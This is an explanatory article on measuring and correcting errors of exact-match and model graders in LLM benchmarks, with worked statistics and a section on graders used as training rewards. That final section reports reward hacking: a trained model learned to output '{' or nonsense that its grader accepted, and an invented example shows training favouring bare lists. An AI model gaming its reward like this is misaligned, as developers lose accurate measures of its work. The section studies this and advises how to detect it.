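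4. Ask people to label every disagreement, and a random sample of the agreements, as correct or wrong. Mix the two groups and hide both verdicts, so that the verdicts can't influence the labels.
5. Estimate each grader's false accepts and false rejects from the labels.

### Net gap and item-level disagreement

Here is an invented example with 1,000 responses to 1,000 different questions:

| | Exact match accepts | Exact match rejects | Total |
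|---|---|---|---|
| Model grader accepts | 675 | 35 | 710 |
| Model grader rejects | 25 | 265 | 290 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The scores are 71% and 70%, so the net gap is 1 point. But the graders disagree on 35 + 25 = 60 responses, an item-level disagreement of 6%. If b is the number of responses that only the model grader accepts, c the number that only exact match accepts, and n the total, then

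net gap = (b − c) / n and item-level disagreement = (b + c) / n.

The net gap is therefore only a minimum for the disagreement, so we can't tell from the small gaps Zhang and colleagues published how often their two graders disagreed. A high agreement rate can also hide a gap between the scores. If the model grader had accepted all 60 disputed responses, agreement would still be 94%, but the scores would differ by 6 points.

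Splitting the table by type of answer can reveal errors that cancel out in the total. Suppose the 1,000 questions include 100 counts and 100 unordered lists. Of the 35 responses that only the model grader accepts, 12 are bare lists given instead of a count. Of the 25 that only exact match accepts, 18 are reordered lists. If the graders don't otherwise disagree on these two types, the model grader's score is 12 percentage points higher than exact match's on counts and 18 points lower on unordered lists.

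A model grader's agreement with people can vary with the type of answer. In *KoAGE* (2026), a benchmark on newly coined Korean words, a model grader and a person agreed on 81.3% of 150 verdicts. The rate was 91% for "word-only answers" but 72% for definitions that depended on how the word was used.

### Kappa and the paired test

Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance. In the example, that is 0.71 × 0.70 + 0.29 × 0.30 = 0.584, so

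κ = (0.94 − 0.584) / (1 − 0.584) ≈ 0.86.

Kappa also depends on how many responses the graders accept. Suppose a better model had answered, so that both graders accepted 925 responses, both rejected 15, and they still disagreed on 60. Agreement would still be 94%, but chance agreement would rise to 0.914 and kappa would fall to 0.30.

*Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) describes a benchmark built on Japanese school tests. Two people scored GPT-5's answers to its open-ended mathematics questions and agreed on 70% of them, yet kappa was 0.00. Kappa is zero whenever one rater gives every answer the same verdict, so one rater may have accepted everything while the other accepted 70%.

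*Reliability without Validity* (2026) nevertheless recommends kappa as the main figure, on the grounds that 80% to 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers with three possible verdicts, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. These figures are inconsistent. With the paper's chance agreement of one third, kappa would be 0.70 to 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of at least 62%. Publishing the four counts as well is safer, because readers can then calculate kappa themselves.

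Correlation with human scores is weaker evidence than either measure, because a grader that is consistently too harsh can still correlate well. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 model graders with three experts on 1,994 answers. The graders had the reference answers and could give half credit. Thirty-six of the models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score. Only 27 of those also agreed with individual experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (average kappa 0.801).

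Kappa doesn't show whether one grader accepts more responses than the other. McNemar's test addresses that question and uses only the disagreements. If neither grader were more lenient, the 60 disputed responses would split about 30 to 30. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (35 − 25)² / 60 ≈ 1.67,

which gives a p-value of about 0.20. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. The 95% confidence interval for the net gap runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the data don't establish that either grader is more lenient. They don't make the graders interchangeable either. If the graders disagreed on all 1,000 responses and the split were 500 to 500, the test would find no difference at all.

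The test assumes that the disagreements are independent, which is reasonable with one response per question. Repeated runs on the same questions break that assumption and can make the p-value too small, as in Park and colleagues' comparison on exam questions.

One solution is to keep a single response per question, and another is to resample whole questions. With ten runs on each of 100 questions, for example, the evaluator draws 100 questions at random with replacement, keeps all ten runs of each, and recalculates the net gap. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a confidence interval. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) resampled whole items this way in *JudgeSense*, a study of reworded grading prompts. They also found that some items were not independent, because 250 of them came from only 50 search topics, so they recalculated the intervals by topic as well.

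### Finding out which grader was right

Suppose people label all 60 disagreements in the invented example and one in five of the agreements. Each labelled agreement then stands for five responses.

| Verdicts | Responses | Labelled correct | Labelled wrong | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 675 | 132 | 3 | 660 | 15 |
| Only the model grader accepts | 35 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
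| Only exact match accepts | 25 | 22 | 3 | 22 | 3 |
| Both reject | 265 | 1 | 52 | 5 | 260 |

An estimated 707 responses are correct and 293 are wrong. The model grader has 15 + 15 = 30 false accepts and 22 + 5 = 27 false rejects. Exact match has 15 + 3 = 18 false accepts and 20 + 5 = 25 false rejects.

Half of the model grader's false accepts are responses that exact match also accepted, so an audit limited to disagreements would miss them. Their number is also the least certain part of the estimate, because three wrong responses out of 135 give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 6.4%, or 3 to 43 of the 675 responses that both graders accepted. Extra labels are therefore most useful in this group. A likely cause of these errors is a wrong reference answer, which people will notice only if they check the question itself.

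One person may be enough to label short factual answers. Thakur and colleagues had three people grade answers to 1,200 TriviaQA questions. Each grader agreed with the majority 98.5% of the time on average, so the team used one person per answer after that. The experts in *Judge's Verdict* agreed less, which is a reason to use at least two people for answers that can earn partial credit.

A program can sometimes replace the human labels. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, as graders. Each graded 64,824 responses to mathematics, science and general-reasoning questions. The graders had the reference answer, and a program supplied the true verdicts. When limited to a ten-token verdict, the three best graders were right about 89% to 90% of the time. Roughly 60% to 65% of their errors were false accepts.

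That figure is a share of errors, which can be quite different from the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts. For example, if a grader is right 90% of the time, 65% of its errors are false accepts, and 25% of the responses are wrong, it accepts 26% of the wrong responses and rejects under 5% of the correct ones.

The figure may also make the graders look more lenient than they were. The program labels a response as wrong if it can't extract an answer, so a grader that finds the correct answer in such a response and accepts it is counted as making a false accept. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice benchmark, the three best graders scored 79.4% to 79.5%, and several others scored almost the same when allowed to reason at length. Comparing a chosen option with the reference should be easy, so a common ceiling near 80% could come from errors in the program's labels, though the graders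 could also share the same weakness. Having people read a sample of the supposed false accepts would show which explanation is right.

### Correcting a score for known errors

A grader's sensitivity is the share of correct responses it accepts, and its specificity is the share of wrong responses it rejects. In the invented audit, the model grader accepts 680 of the 707 correct responses, a sensitivity of 0.96, and rejects 263 of the 293 wrong ones, a specificity of 0.90.

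The observed score combines correct responses that the grader accepts with wrong responses that it also accepts:

observed = sensitivity × true accuracy + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true accuracy).

Solving for the true accuracy gives

true accuracy = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula. With an observed score of 0.70, a specificity of 0.90 and a sensitivity of 0.98, the corrected accuracy is 0.60 / 0.88 ≈ 0.682. Swapping the two rates would wrongly give 0.773.

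Whether the observed score needs correcting up or down depends on the true accuracy. With these two rates, false accepts and false rejects cancel out when 83.3% of the responses are correct. The observed score is too high for a model below that accuracy, because there are more wrong responses to accept by mistake, and too low for a model above it.

The error rates are themselves estimates, which widens the margin of error. Let p be the observed score on n responses and θ the corrected accuracy. Let q₁ be the sensitivity measured on m₁ correct responses and q₀ the specificity measured on m₀ wrong ones. The variance of θ is then approximately

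[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

If the 0.70 comes from 1,000 responses and people labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong ones, the 95% interval for the true accuracy is about 0.64 to 0.73. The correction moved the score by less than 2 points, while the margin of error is more than 4 points either way. The correction is still worth making because grading more responses never removes the error in a raw score. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with a less accurate grader, the usual interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval did about 95% of the time.

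An evaluator could also skip the model grader and estimate accuracy from the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the model grader's scores gives a more precise estimate from the same number of labels. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even if the model can grade unlimited responses. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was accurate enough. Matching short answers to a reference is usually easier, so a good grader may well pass this threshold on lists and numbers.

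The invented audit doesn't need the formula, because its labels already give a true accuracy of 70.7%. The formula is useful when an evaluator measures the grader's two error rates once and applies them to later scores. It still works if the share of correct responses changes, but only if both error rates stay the same.

### Error rates from another model's answers

The error rates may change when a different model writes the responses. A grader that accepts bare lists will have lower specificity on a model that often gives them than on one that always states a number.

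*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where an LLM grader ranked two models in the wrong order and correcting the scores made the error larger. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% interval for Gemma's score minus Qwen's was entirely negative.

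Fiedler explains the failure with J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. It was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, compared with 0.88 in the worked example above. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch between the two models.

PPI++, a method that needs labelled responses from each model, did better. It adjusts the accuracy of the labelled responses by the difference between the grader's average verdicts on the test set and on the labelled set. When J is low, it gives the grader's verdicts little weight. For the biology comparison, it put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was still much too large.

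Fiedler recommends publishing both error rates and J with confidence intervals, the number of labels, and whether the compared models share one set of error rates. A comparison should also report the difference in J between the models. If J is low or differs a lot between the models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of picking the correction with the most favourable result.

### Altered answers with a known verdict

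A random sample of responses may contain very few reordered or bare lists, but an evaluator can create as many as needed by altering correct answers so that the right verdict is known in advance.

| Correct answer | Alteration | Verdict it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered list | Reverse the items | Accept |
| Ordered list | Reverse the items | Reject |
| List | Delete one item | Reject |
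| List | Add one item that doesn't belong | Reject |
| Count of 18 | Change it to 17 or 19 | Reject |
| Count of 18 | Replace it with all 18 names | Reject under the number-only policy, accept under the complete-list policy |
| Count of 18 | Replace it with 17 of the names | Reject |

These verdicts apply to all-or-nothing grading. With partial credit, deleting or adding an item should lower the score, but not necessarily to zero. Someone should also check that the added item is wrong.

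The evaluator should submit each unaltered answer to the grader several times before testing altered versions. If the grader rejects some of the unaltered answers or changes its verdict between runs, the alterations can't be the cause of those errors. The evaluator should run the same tests on exact match, because they can also reveal bugs in the program, such as a splitting rule that drops the first item.

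If a grader makes no errors on 300 altered answers to different questions, its error rate for that alteration is probably below 1%. The effect on a benchmark score also depends on how often models write such answers. A grader that rejects 30% of correct lists because their items are in a different order lowers a model's score by 3 points if 10% of the model's responses are such lists, and by almost nothing if the model usually keeps the expected order.

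### What studies of altered answers and reworded prompts found

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes two kinds of change. Some, such as a new tone or a different output format, should not change the grader's verdict. Others make a response worse, for example by removing its last part or inserting a factual error. A second model checks each change before the grader receives the altered version.

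The table shows the results for GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems. The ranges cover two different models that wrote the alterations.

| Grader | Accuracy on unaltered answers | Verdicts changed by harmless edits | Damaged answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0–96.8% | 0.7% | 41.1–54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0–98.4% | 0.3–0.6% | 48.6–67.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.4–90.8% | 3.6–3.9% | 9.2–10.0% |

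Graders with 96% to 98% accuracy therefore missed about a third to more than half of the damaged answers. Some of these misses may be reasonable, since an arithmetic answer can lose its last sentence or break a formatting rule and still give the right number. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's detection rate was also 19 percentage points higher for one model's alterations than for the other's. Hassell and colleagues don't list a reference answer among the grader's inputs, and a grader that has one should detect a changed number much more easily. Their results are a good reason to test for missed errors separately, but they don't provide an error rate for graders that have the reference answer.

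*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) used changes closer to those in the table of alterations, including altered numbers, deleted names and shuffled sentences. The grader, a compressed 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, had to choose between the original text and the damaged one. Excluding ties, it chose the original 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. When the two texts swapped places, it made the same choice for only 63% of the English pairs and 48% of the Swahili pairs.

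There were only ten original texts per language, and KC doesn't report the results for each kind of damage, so we don't know how often the grader noticed an altered number. *BabelJudge* also treats shuffling as damage, which is reasonable for the sentences of an explanation. Shuffling an unordered list, however, should not change the verdict, so the expected verdict has to depend on the question as well as the alteration.

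Rewording a grader's instructions can also change its verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave 25 graders 880 items under two prompts with the same meaning, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each prompt unchanged to measure the graders' ordinary variation, which they subtracted from the effect of the wording. Beyond that variation, rewording reduced agreement by an average of 5.7 percentage points when graders judged whether statements were true, and by 18.1 points when they rated summaries from one to five. Grouping the five ratings into high and low removed more than half of the loss for summaries, which supports using simple correct-or-wrong verdicts.

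These graders had no reference answers either, so the prompt's wording may matter less when a grader compares a response with a reference. An evaluator can check this by repeating part of the audit with a reworded prompt.

The software used to run a model grader can also affect how consistent its verdicts are. When Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated a prompt through a direct connection, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same true-or-false verdict every time. When they sent the items in batches of fifty through an agent program, it repeated its verdict only 91% of the time. For the summary ratings, the rate fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. An audit should therefore run the model grader with the same software, settings and batch size as the benchmark.

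## Choosing a grader for each type of answer

Exact match suits answers that have only one correct form. Raschka gives classification labels as the clearest example. If the only allowed outputs are "positive" and "negative", comparing two strings is enough to grade the answer. A count such as 18 is almost as simple to grade, since a program can easily convert "eighteen" to "18". Names and phrases vary much more, and exact match does clearly worse than a model grader on them.

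### Correct names that exact match rejects

The best recent figures come from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*. Two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B, gave short answers to questions from three benchmarks. People judged 115 of the answers correct and 26 wrong. Exact match rejected 48 of the correct answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. With only 26 wrong answers in the sample, exact match could still accept as many as about 11% of wrong answers in general.

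Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases of the reference. Others were rejected because the reference list was incomplete or partly wrong. The researchers audited 52 questions and found errors in 11 of the reference lists. A looser program, which accepts any response that contains a reference answer, cut the false rejections from 48 to 19 but accepted two wrong answers.

The researchers then graded 998 new answers from five older systems, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People labelled 400 of them and could judge 384 as correct or wrong. The table shows the estimated error rates. For graders that give partial credit, these are the average credit given to wrong answers and the average credit withheld from correct ones.

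| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| Response contains a reference answer | 5.8% | 28.4% |
| Model grader, yes or no | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Model grader, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

Exact match did far worse here than on the short answers, partly because these systems sometimes wrote whole sentences, such as "The largest city in Ohio is Columbus." The yes-or-no model grader rejected that answer too, because the reference list still listed Cleveland.

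Outdated and incomplete references probably explain most of the model grader's false rejects. The benchmark's labels mark about half of the sampled answers as incorrect, but the researchers estimate that 30% of those are factually correct. These mislabeled answers make up about 22% of all the correct answers in the sample, close to the 19.8% that the yes-or-no grader rejected. The grader would probably reject fewer correct answers on a benchmark with better references.

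FactForm, the researchers' proposed grader, reduces this problem by using evidence beyond the references. It normally accepts a response that matches a reference. Otherwise, a model reads a short note based on Wikipedia passages and fills in a fixed form, which a program converts into a score. The search for those passages uses only the question, so the response can't influence the evidence.

The extra evidence helps mainly when the references have gaps. On answers that the benchmark already marked correct, the yes-or-no grader made fewer errors than FactForm. The extra evidence can also lead FactForm to accept a wrong number. For example, on a question about which Beaufort scale number equates to a gale, the reference answer is 8. Exact match and the yes-or-no grader rejected the response "9", but FactForm gave it 0.98 out of 1 because its note loosely described a gale as spanning forces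 8 and 9. For counts and exact figures with reliable references, a plain comparison with the reference is safer.

Ho, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, also found exact match weak on short answers. They used four benchmarks in which models answer questions about a passage, and hand-graded 1,288 answers from eight models. On average, exact match correlated with the human verdicts at 0.22, token F1 at 0.40, and the best model grader, Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.85.

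The hand-graded sample may exaggerate the contrast. Llama 3.1 70B matched the reference exactly on 34% to 61% of questions in the four full test sets, but on none of the 161 questions in the sample. A random sample would almost never produce that result, so this one probably contains too many questions on which exact match fails. The correlation of 0.22 is therefore a poor guide to how well exact match works on a typical set of questions.

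Some exact-match failures are easy to fix. Exact match rejected "93.5%" where the reference was 93.5, and "38 years" where it was 38. A program that parses numbers and units would accept both. It would need a list of aliases to accept "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" for "EPA", so a model grader is more useful there.

### How false rejects can change a decision

False rejects can do more than lower a score. The main subject of *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* is how to decide which of a model's answers to trust. A model can state how likely its answer is to be correct, and developers may use that figure directly or recalibrate it first. They usually choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average of

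(p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose an answer is correct, the model's raw confidence is 1.00, and a recalibrated rule gives 0.72. The penalty is 0 for the raw confidence and about 0.08 for the recalibrated rule. If exact match wrongly rejects the answer, y becomes 0 and the penalties become 1 and about 0.52, so the grading error makes the less confident rule look much better.

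On the 141 short answers, the rules chosen with exact-match labels appeared to beat raw confidence by 0.239. Measured against human labels, they were worse than raw confidence by 0.103. If a system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, it would accept 57 fewer correct answers and only 8 fewer wrong ones per 100 answers with these rules than with raw confidence.

A second test on new questions gave a much smaller loss of 0.017, with a confidence interval that included zero. Model graders didn't reliably avoid the problem either. They chose the same rule as people did on the first set of questions, but not on the second, where the rules were close.

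### Exact match first, then a model grader

Fallback grading tries to combine the strengths of both graders. A program accepts every exact match, and a model grader sees only the responses that fail. Ho and colleagues recommend this order, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, use it in a study on training AI agents. For questions that require searching Wikipedia, their procedure is:

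1. Accept the response if its extracted answer exactly matches any reference answer.
2. If there is no match but the response contains an extracted answer, send it to GPT-5.6 Luna with the question and the references.
3. Have the model explain its comparison in one to three sentences and then return "correct" or "incorrect".

The model grader's instructions allow aliases, abbreviations and a different level of detail. For mathematics, though, a program compares answers symbolically, and the model grades only problems whose reference answer is a description in words.

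Fallback grading accepts a response if either exact match or the model grader would accept it. If the model grader gives the same verdicts as it would alone, fallback grading never has more false rejects than either grader alone, and never fewer false accepts.

In the invented audit of 1,000 responses, exact match had 18 false accepts and 25 false rejects, and the model grader had 30 and 27. Fallback grading would have 33 false accepts and only 5 false rejects. That is the fewest errors overall, but its score of 73.5% would be further from the true accuracy of 70.7% than exact match's 70% or the model grader's 71%, because nearly all its errors are false accepts, which raise the score.

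### The same rule on counts, lists and names

Whether fallback grading helps depends on the type of answer. Here are three invented sets of 200 questions.

**Counts.** The model gives 120 right numbers, 60 wrong numbers and 20 bare lists, and the evaluator requires a number. Exact match gives the correct score of 60%. A model grader that accepts every bare list gives 70%. Fallback grading also gives 70%, because the bare lists fail exact match and go to that grader.

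**Unordered lists.** Of the model's 200 lists, 100 are complete, and 50 of those are in a different order from the reference. Set match gives the correct score of 50%. A model grader that rejects a tenth of the reordered lists but makes no other errors gives 47.5%. Fallback after set match gives 50%, because set match accepts all the complete lists and only the incomplete ones go to the model grader. If the program compared sequences instead, it would accept only the 50 lists in the reference order, and fallback would raise the score to 47.5%. If the model grader also accepted a tenth of the 100 incomplete lists, fallback after set match would give 55%.

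**Names.** The model gives 150 right names and 50 wrong ones, so its true accuracy is 75%. If exact match misses 42% of the right names, it accepts 87 and gives a score of 43.5%. If the model grader accepts the same 87 names, 56 of the 63 that exact match missed, and two of the wrong names, the score is 72.5%, whether the grader is used alone or as a fallback for exact match.

| Type of answer | True accuracy | Exact match or set match | Model grader | Fallback |
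|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Unordered lists | 50% | 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| Names | 75% | 43.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| All 600 questions | 61.7% | 51.2% | 63.3% | 64.2% |

Using exact match for counts, set match for lists and fallback for names would give an overall score of 60.8%. More importantly, this combination makes 9 wrong verdicts, compared with 63 for the programs alone, 34 for the model grader and 29 for fallback on everything.

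### A grader for each type

The table gives a default for each type of answer. It assumes that a "how many" question requires a number.

| Type of answer | Comparison | Model grader as fallback? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label or multiple-choice letter | String equality | No | The program can't find the answer |
| Count | Equality of whole numbers | No | A model grader accepts a bare list |
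| Year or identifier | Exact equality, with identifiers as text | No | A tolerance accepts a near miss |
| Measured or calculated number | Numbers in the same unit, with a recorded tolerance | Only to read the number and unit | The tolerance doesn't suit the question |
| Unordered list | Set match | For single items that have several names | A list with a missing item passes |
| Ordered list | Sequence equality | For single items, position by position | Set match accepts the wrong order |
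| Name or short phrase | Exact match with known aliases | Yes | The references are incomplete |
| Formula | Symbolic comparison | Yes | The question requires a particular form |
| Explanation | Model grader with a reference answer | Not applicable | A fluent response hides an error |

For lists, the fallback applies to single items, as in KnowledgeBerg.

Long sequences are hard for model graders. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,817 responses with reference answers and verified verdicts. On the 468 responses with sequences as answers, GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict 88.3% of the time, but its F1 score for identifying correct responses was only 43.3%. Accuracy was much higher than F1 because most of these responses were wrong. On numbers, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 64.1%.

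These error rates describe mainly disputed responses rather than typical ones, because the team removed responses on which several models agreed. They found that most of the disputed responses were wrong and suggest that model graders may lean towards false accepts. But if the models answering these hard questions were usually wrong, most disputed responses would be wrong even without that leaning.

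The test's annotation rules also make grading depend on the question as much as on the answer type. A response that gives one of several valid answers is correct if the question asks for any one of them, but wrong if it asks for all of them. A formula equivalent to the reference is normally correct, but not if the question asks for the simplest form and the formula can be simplified further. These requirements belong in the question's record, along with order and tolerance.

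### Output format and failed extraction

A fixed output format lets a program do more of the grading. Besides a field for a count, the answering model could use an "items" field for a list of strings, and separate fields for a measurement's number and unit. JSON, a common text format for named fields, works well for this.

Evaluators should also set the clean-up rules before the test. An evaluator who adds rules after reading one model's mistakes will usually help that model more than the others. If a rule turns out to be wrong, the fair solution is to correct it and regrade every model.

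Some responses will still break the format. A program should record "no answer found" separately from "wrong answer", even if both score zero, so that readers can tell formatting failures from errors.

Mathematical answers are particularly prone to parsing errors. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a widely used program for comparing mathematical answers, can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. Parsing can also change the reference answer. Submitting the reference answers as responses will reveal such faults.

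When extraction fails, a model can look for the number without grading the answer. The evaluator gives it the question and the response, and asks it to copy the stated number or return "none" if there isn't one. The evaluator leaves out the reference answer so that it can't influence what the model returns. A program then compares the number with the reference. If a long response ends with "so there are 18 in total", the model should return 18. If the response is a list with no stated total, the model should return "none", though the evaluator needs to check that it doesn't count the names itself.

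Model graders can fail to return a verdict too. GPT-6.1 Terra returned no verdict for 8% to 13% of the 998 answers when its prompt allowed this. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that 79% to 89% of the answers that four earlier model graders marked "cannot judge" were correct. Counting such answers as wrong would therefore add many false rejects. Leaving them out would also bias the score, because they tend to be more disputed. A person or a second grader should decide whether they are correct.

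### Cost and repeatability

Exact match costs almost nothing. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, two runs of an ordinary model grader cost about $0.0008 per answer, and FactForm cost $0.0034. For 10,000 answers that is about $8 and $34, so price is rarely a reason to avoid a model grader in a single evaluation. Human grading takes much longer, and the two annotators in that study spent about 1.0 and 1.7 minutes on each answer because they looked up the facts.

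Fallback grading reduces the number of model calls. In the example with names, the model grader would receive 113 of the 200 responses. This reduction matters more in training, where a grader may have to judge millions of responses.

Repeatability is a stronger argument for programs. The yes-or-no model grader changed its verdict on about 1.8% of answers between two runs with the same model and prompt. That alone could reverse the ranking of two answering models whose scores differ by one point. Companies can also update a hosted model without notice, so an evaluator should save the verdicts and record the exact model version. With fallback grading, only the verdicts on responses that aren't exact matches can change.

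### When the grade is a training reward

Developers also use graders to train models by reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, the grader gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the training program makes rewarded responses more likely. A false accept does more damage in training than in a test, because the model learns to repeat the wrong answer.

Suppose a model gives the right number for 60% of "how many" questions, and the grader accepts every bare list. Answering with a number earns an average reward of 0.6 and answering with a bare list earns 1, so training would favour bare lists. If the model switched to them completely, its average reward would reach 1, but it would no longer answer any of the questions with a number.

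The arithmetic of a common training method, group relative policy optimisation, shows how strong the effect of one error can be. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues describe it, the model writes several responses to the same question, and each response gets an advantage

A = (r − μ) / σ,

where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the response more likely. If all eight responses in a group are wrong and the grader rejects them all, every advantage is set to zero and the model learns nothing from their rewards. If the grader wrongly accepts one bare list, that response gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38.

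False rejects also harm training. If the grader rejects the only correct response in a group, the model misses a chance to learn from it. If the grader accepts other correct responses in the group, training makes the rejected one less likely. But the model can still earn the reward by giving the right answer in a form that the grader accepts, whereas a false accept rewards it for a wrong answer.

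*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers, which are programs that try to recognise equivalent mathematical answers, on four sets of mathematics problems. It measured how often they accepted wrong answers and how often they rejected correct ones. More than 98% of the responses they accepted were correct, but they also rejected some correct answers, such as 45° where the reference was π/4.

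The paper's headline figure, that rule-based checkers recognise only 86% of correct answers, matches the average for the simplest of the three programs, which mostly compares strings. The other two averaged 92% and 93%. On a broader set of science questions, however, all three missed at least 42% of correct answers.

The team then added a small DeepSeek model as a fallback. It corrected about half of the false rejections on three of the datasets and a fifth on the fourth, Skywork-OR1. It also accepted more wrong answers. On Skywork-OR1, the share of accepted responses that were wrong rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

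Next, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with different graders. The table shows its average score on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0 |
| Rule-based checker | 55.0 |
| Fallback to a general 1.5-billion-parameter model | 57.3 |
| Fallback to the same model after extra training as a grader | 55.6 |

The specially trained grader was more accurate than the general model on saved responses, but using it as the reward in training gave a worse result. After about 450 training steps, its rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o rated the responses lower. The answering model had learned to output a single "{" or a long run of nonsense, which the grader accepted. The 55.6 comes from the best point in training, and performance later collapsed.

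Fallback grading didn't help here because a "{" never matches the reference, so the program always passed it to the model grader. A format check would have stopped it. If the answer must be a number, a response that isn't one should get zero without a model call.

The team also tested a range of graders with 13 kinds of fake answer. The specially trained grader accepted empty symbols such as "{" as correct 29.5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.2% for xVerify-3B, a small grader that gives its verdict without reasoning first. When the team used xVerify-3B as the fallback in training, they saw no sign that the answering model was exploiting it. They recommend this kind of grader, although the results for Qwen2.5-72B suggest that a large general model can also resist simple tricks. Even a rare weakness matters in training, because each step in this study produced 8,192 responses,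 and any wrongly accepted response became more likely in the next step.

Other training studies found larger benefits from model graders. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on difficult mathematics problems. Its score on a 500-question selection from the MATH benchmark rose from 34.1 to 63.1 with Math-Verify as the reward, to 81.6 with Qwen2.5-32B as the grader, and to 82.2 with their own 7-billion-parameter grader. Nearly all of the gain over Math-Verify came from using a capable model rather than from special training. The gap is much larger than the 2.3 points that Huang and colleagues found, so it probably depends heavily on the training problems and on how well the grading program parses the responses.

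The type of answer seems to be one reason for such differences. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compared rule-based and model graders as training rewards, and found that a strong model grader is important when answers are hard to verify. It mattered less on DeepScaleR, a set of competition problems, probably because many of the answers are plain numbers. Counts and lists of fixed names are also easy for a program to check, so a model grader adds little and creates a real risk that the model being trained will learn to exploit its mistakes.

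If the answers require a model grader, developers can watch for exploitation of that grader by having a second one check a sample of responses throughout training. Huang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 1,000 questions at each checkpoint. If the reward rises while the share of responses the second grader accepts stays flat or falls, developers have reason to stop and read the responses.
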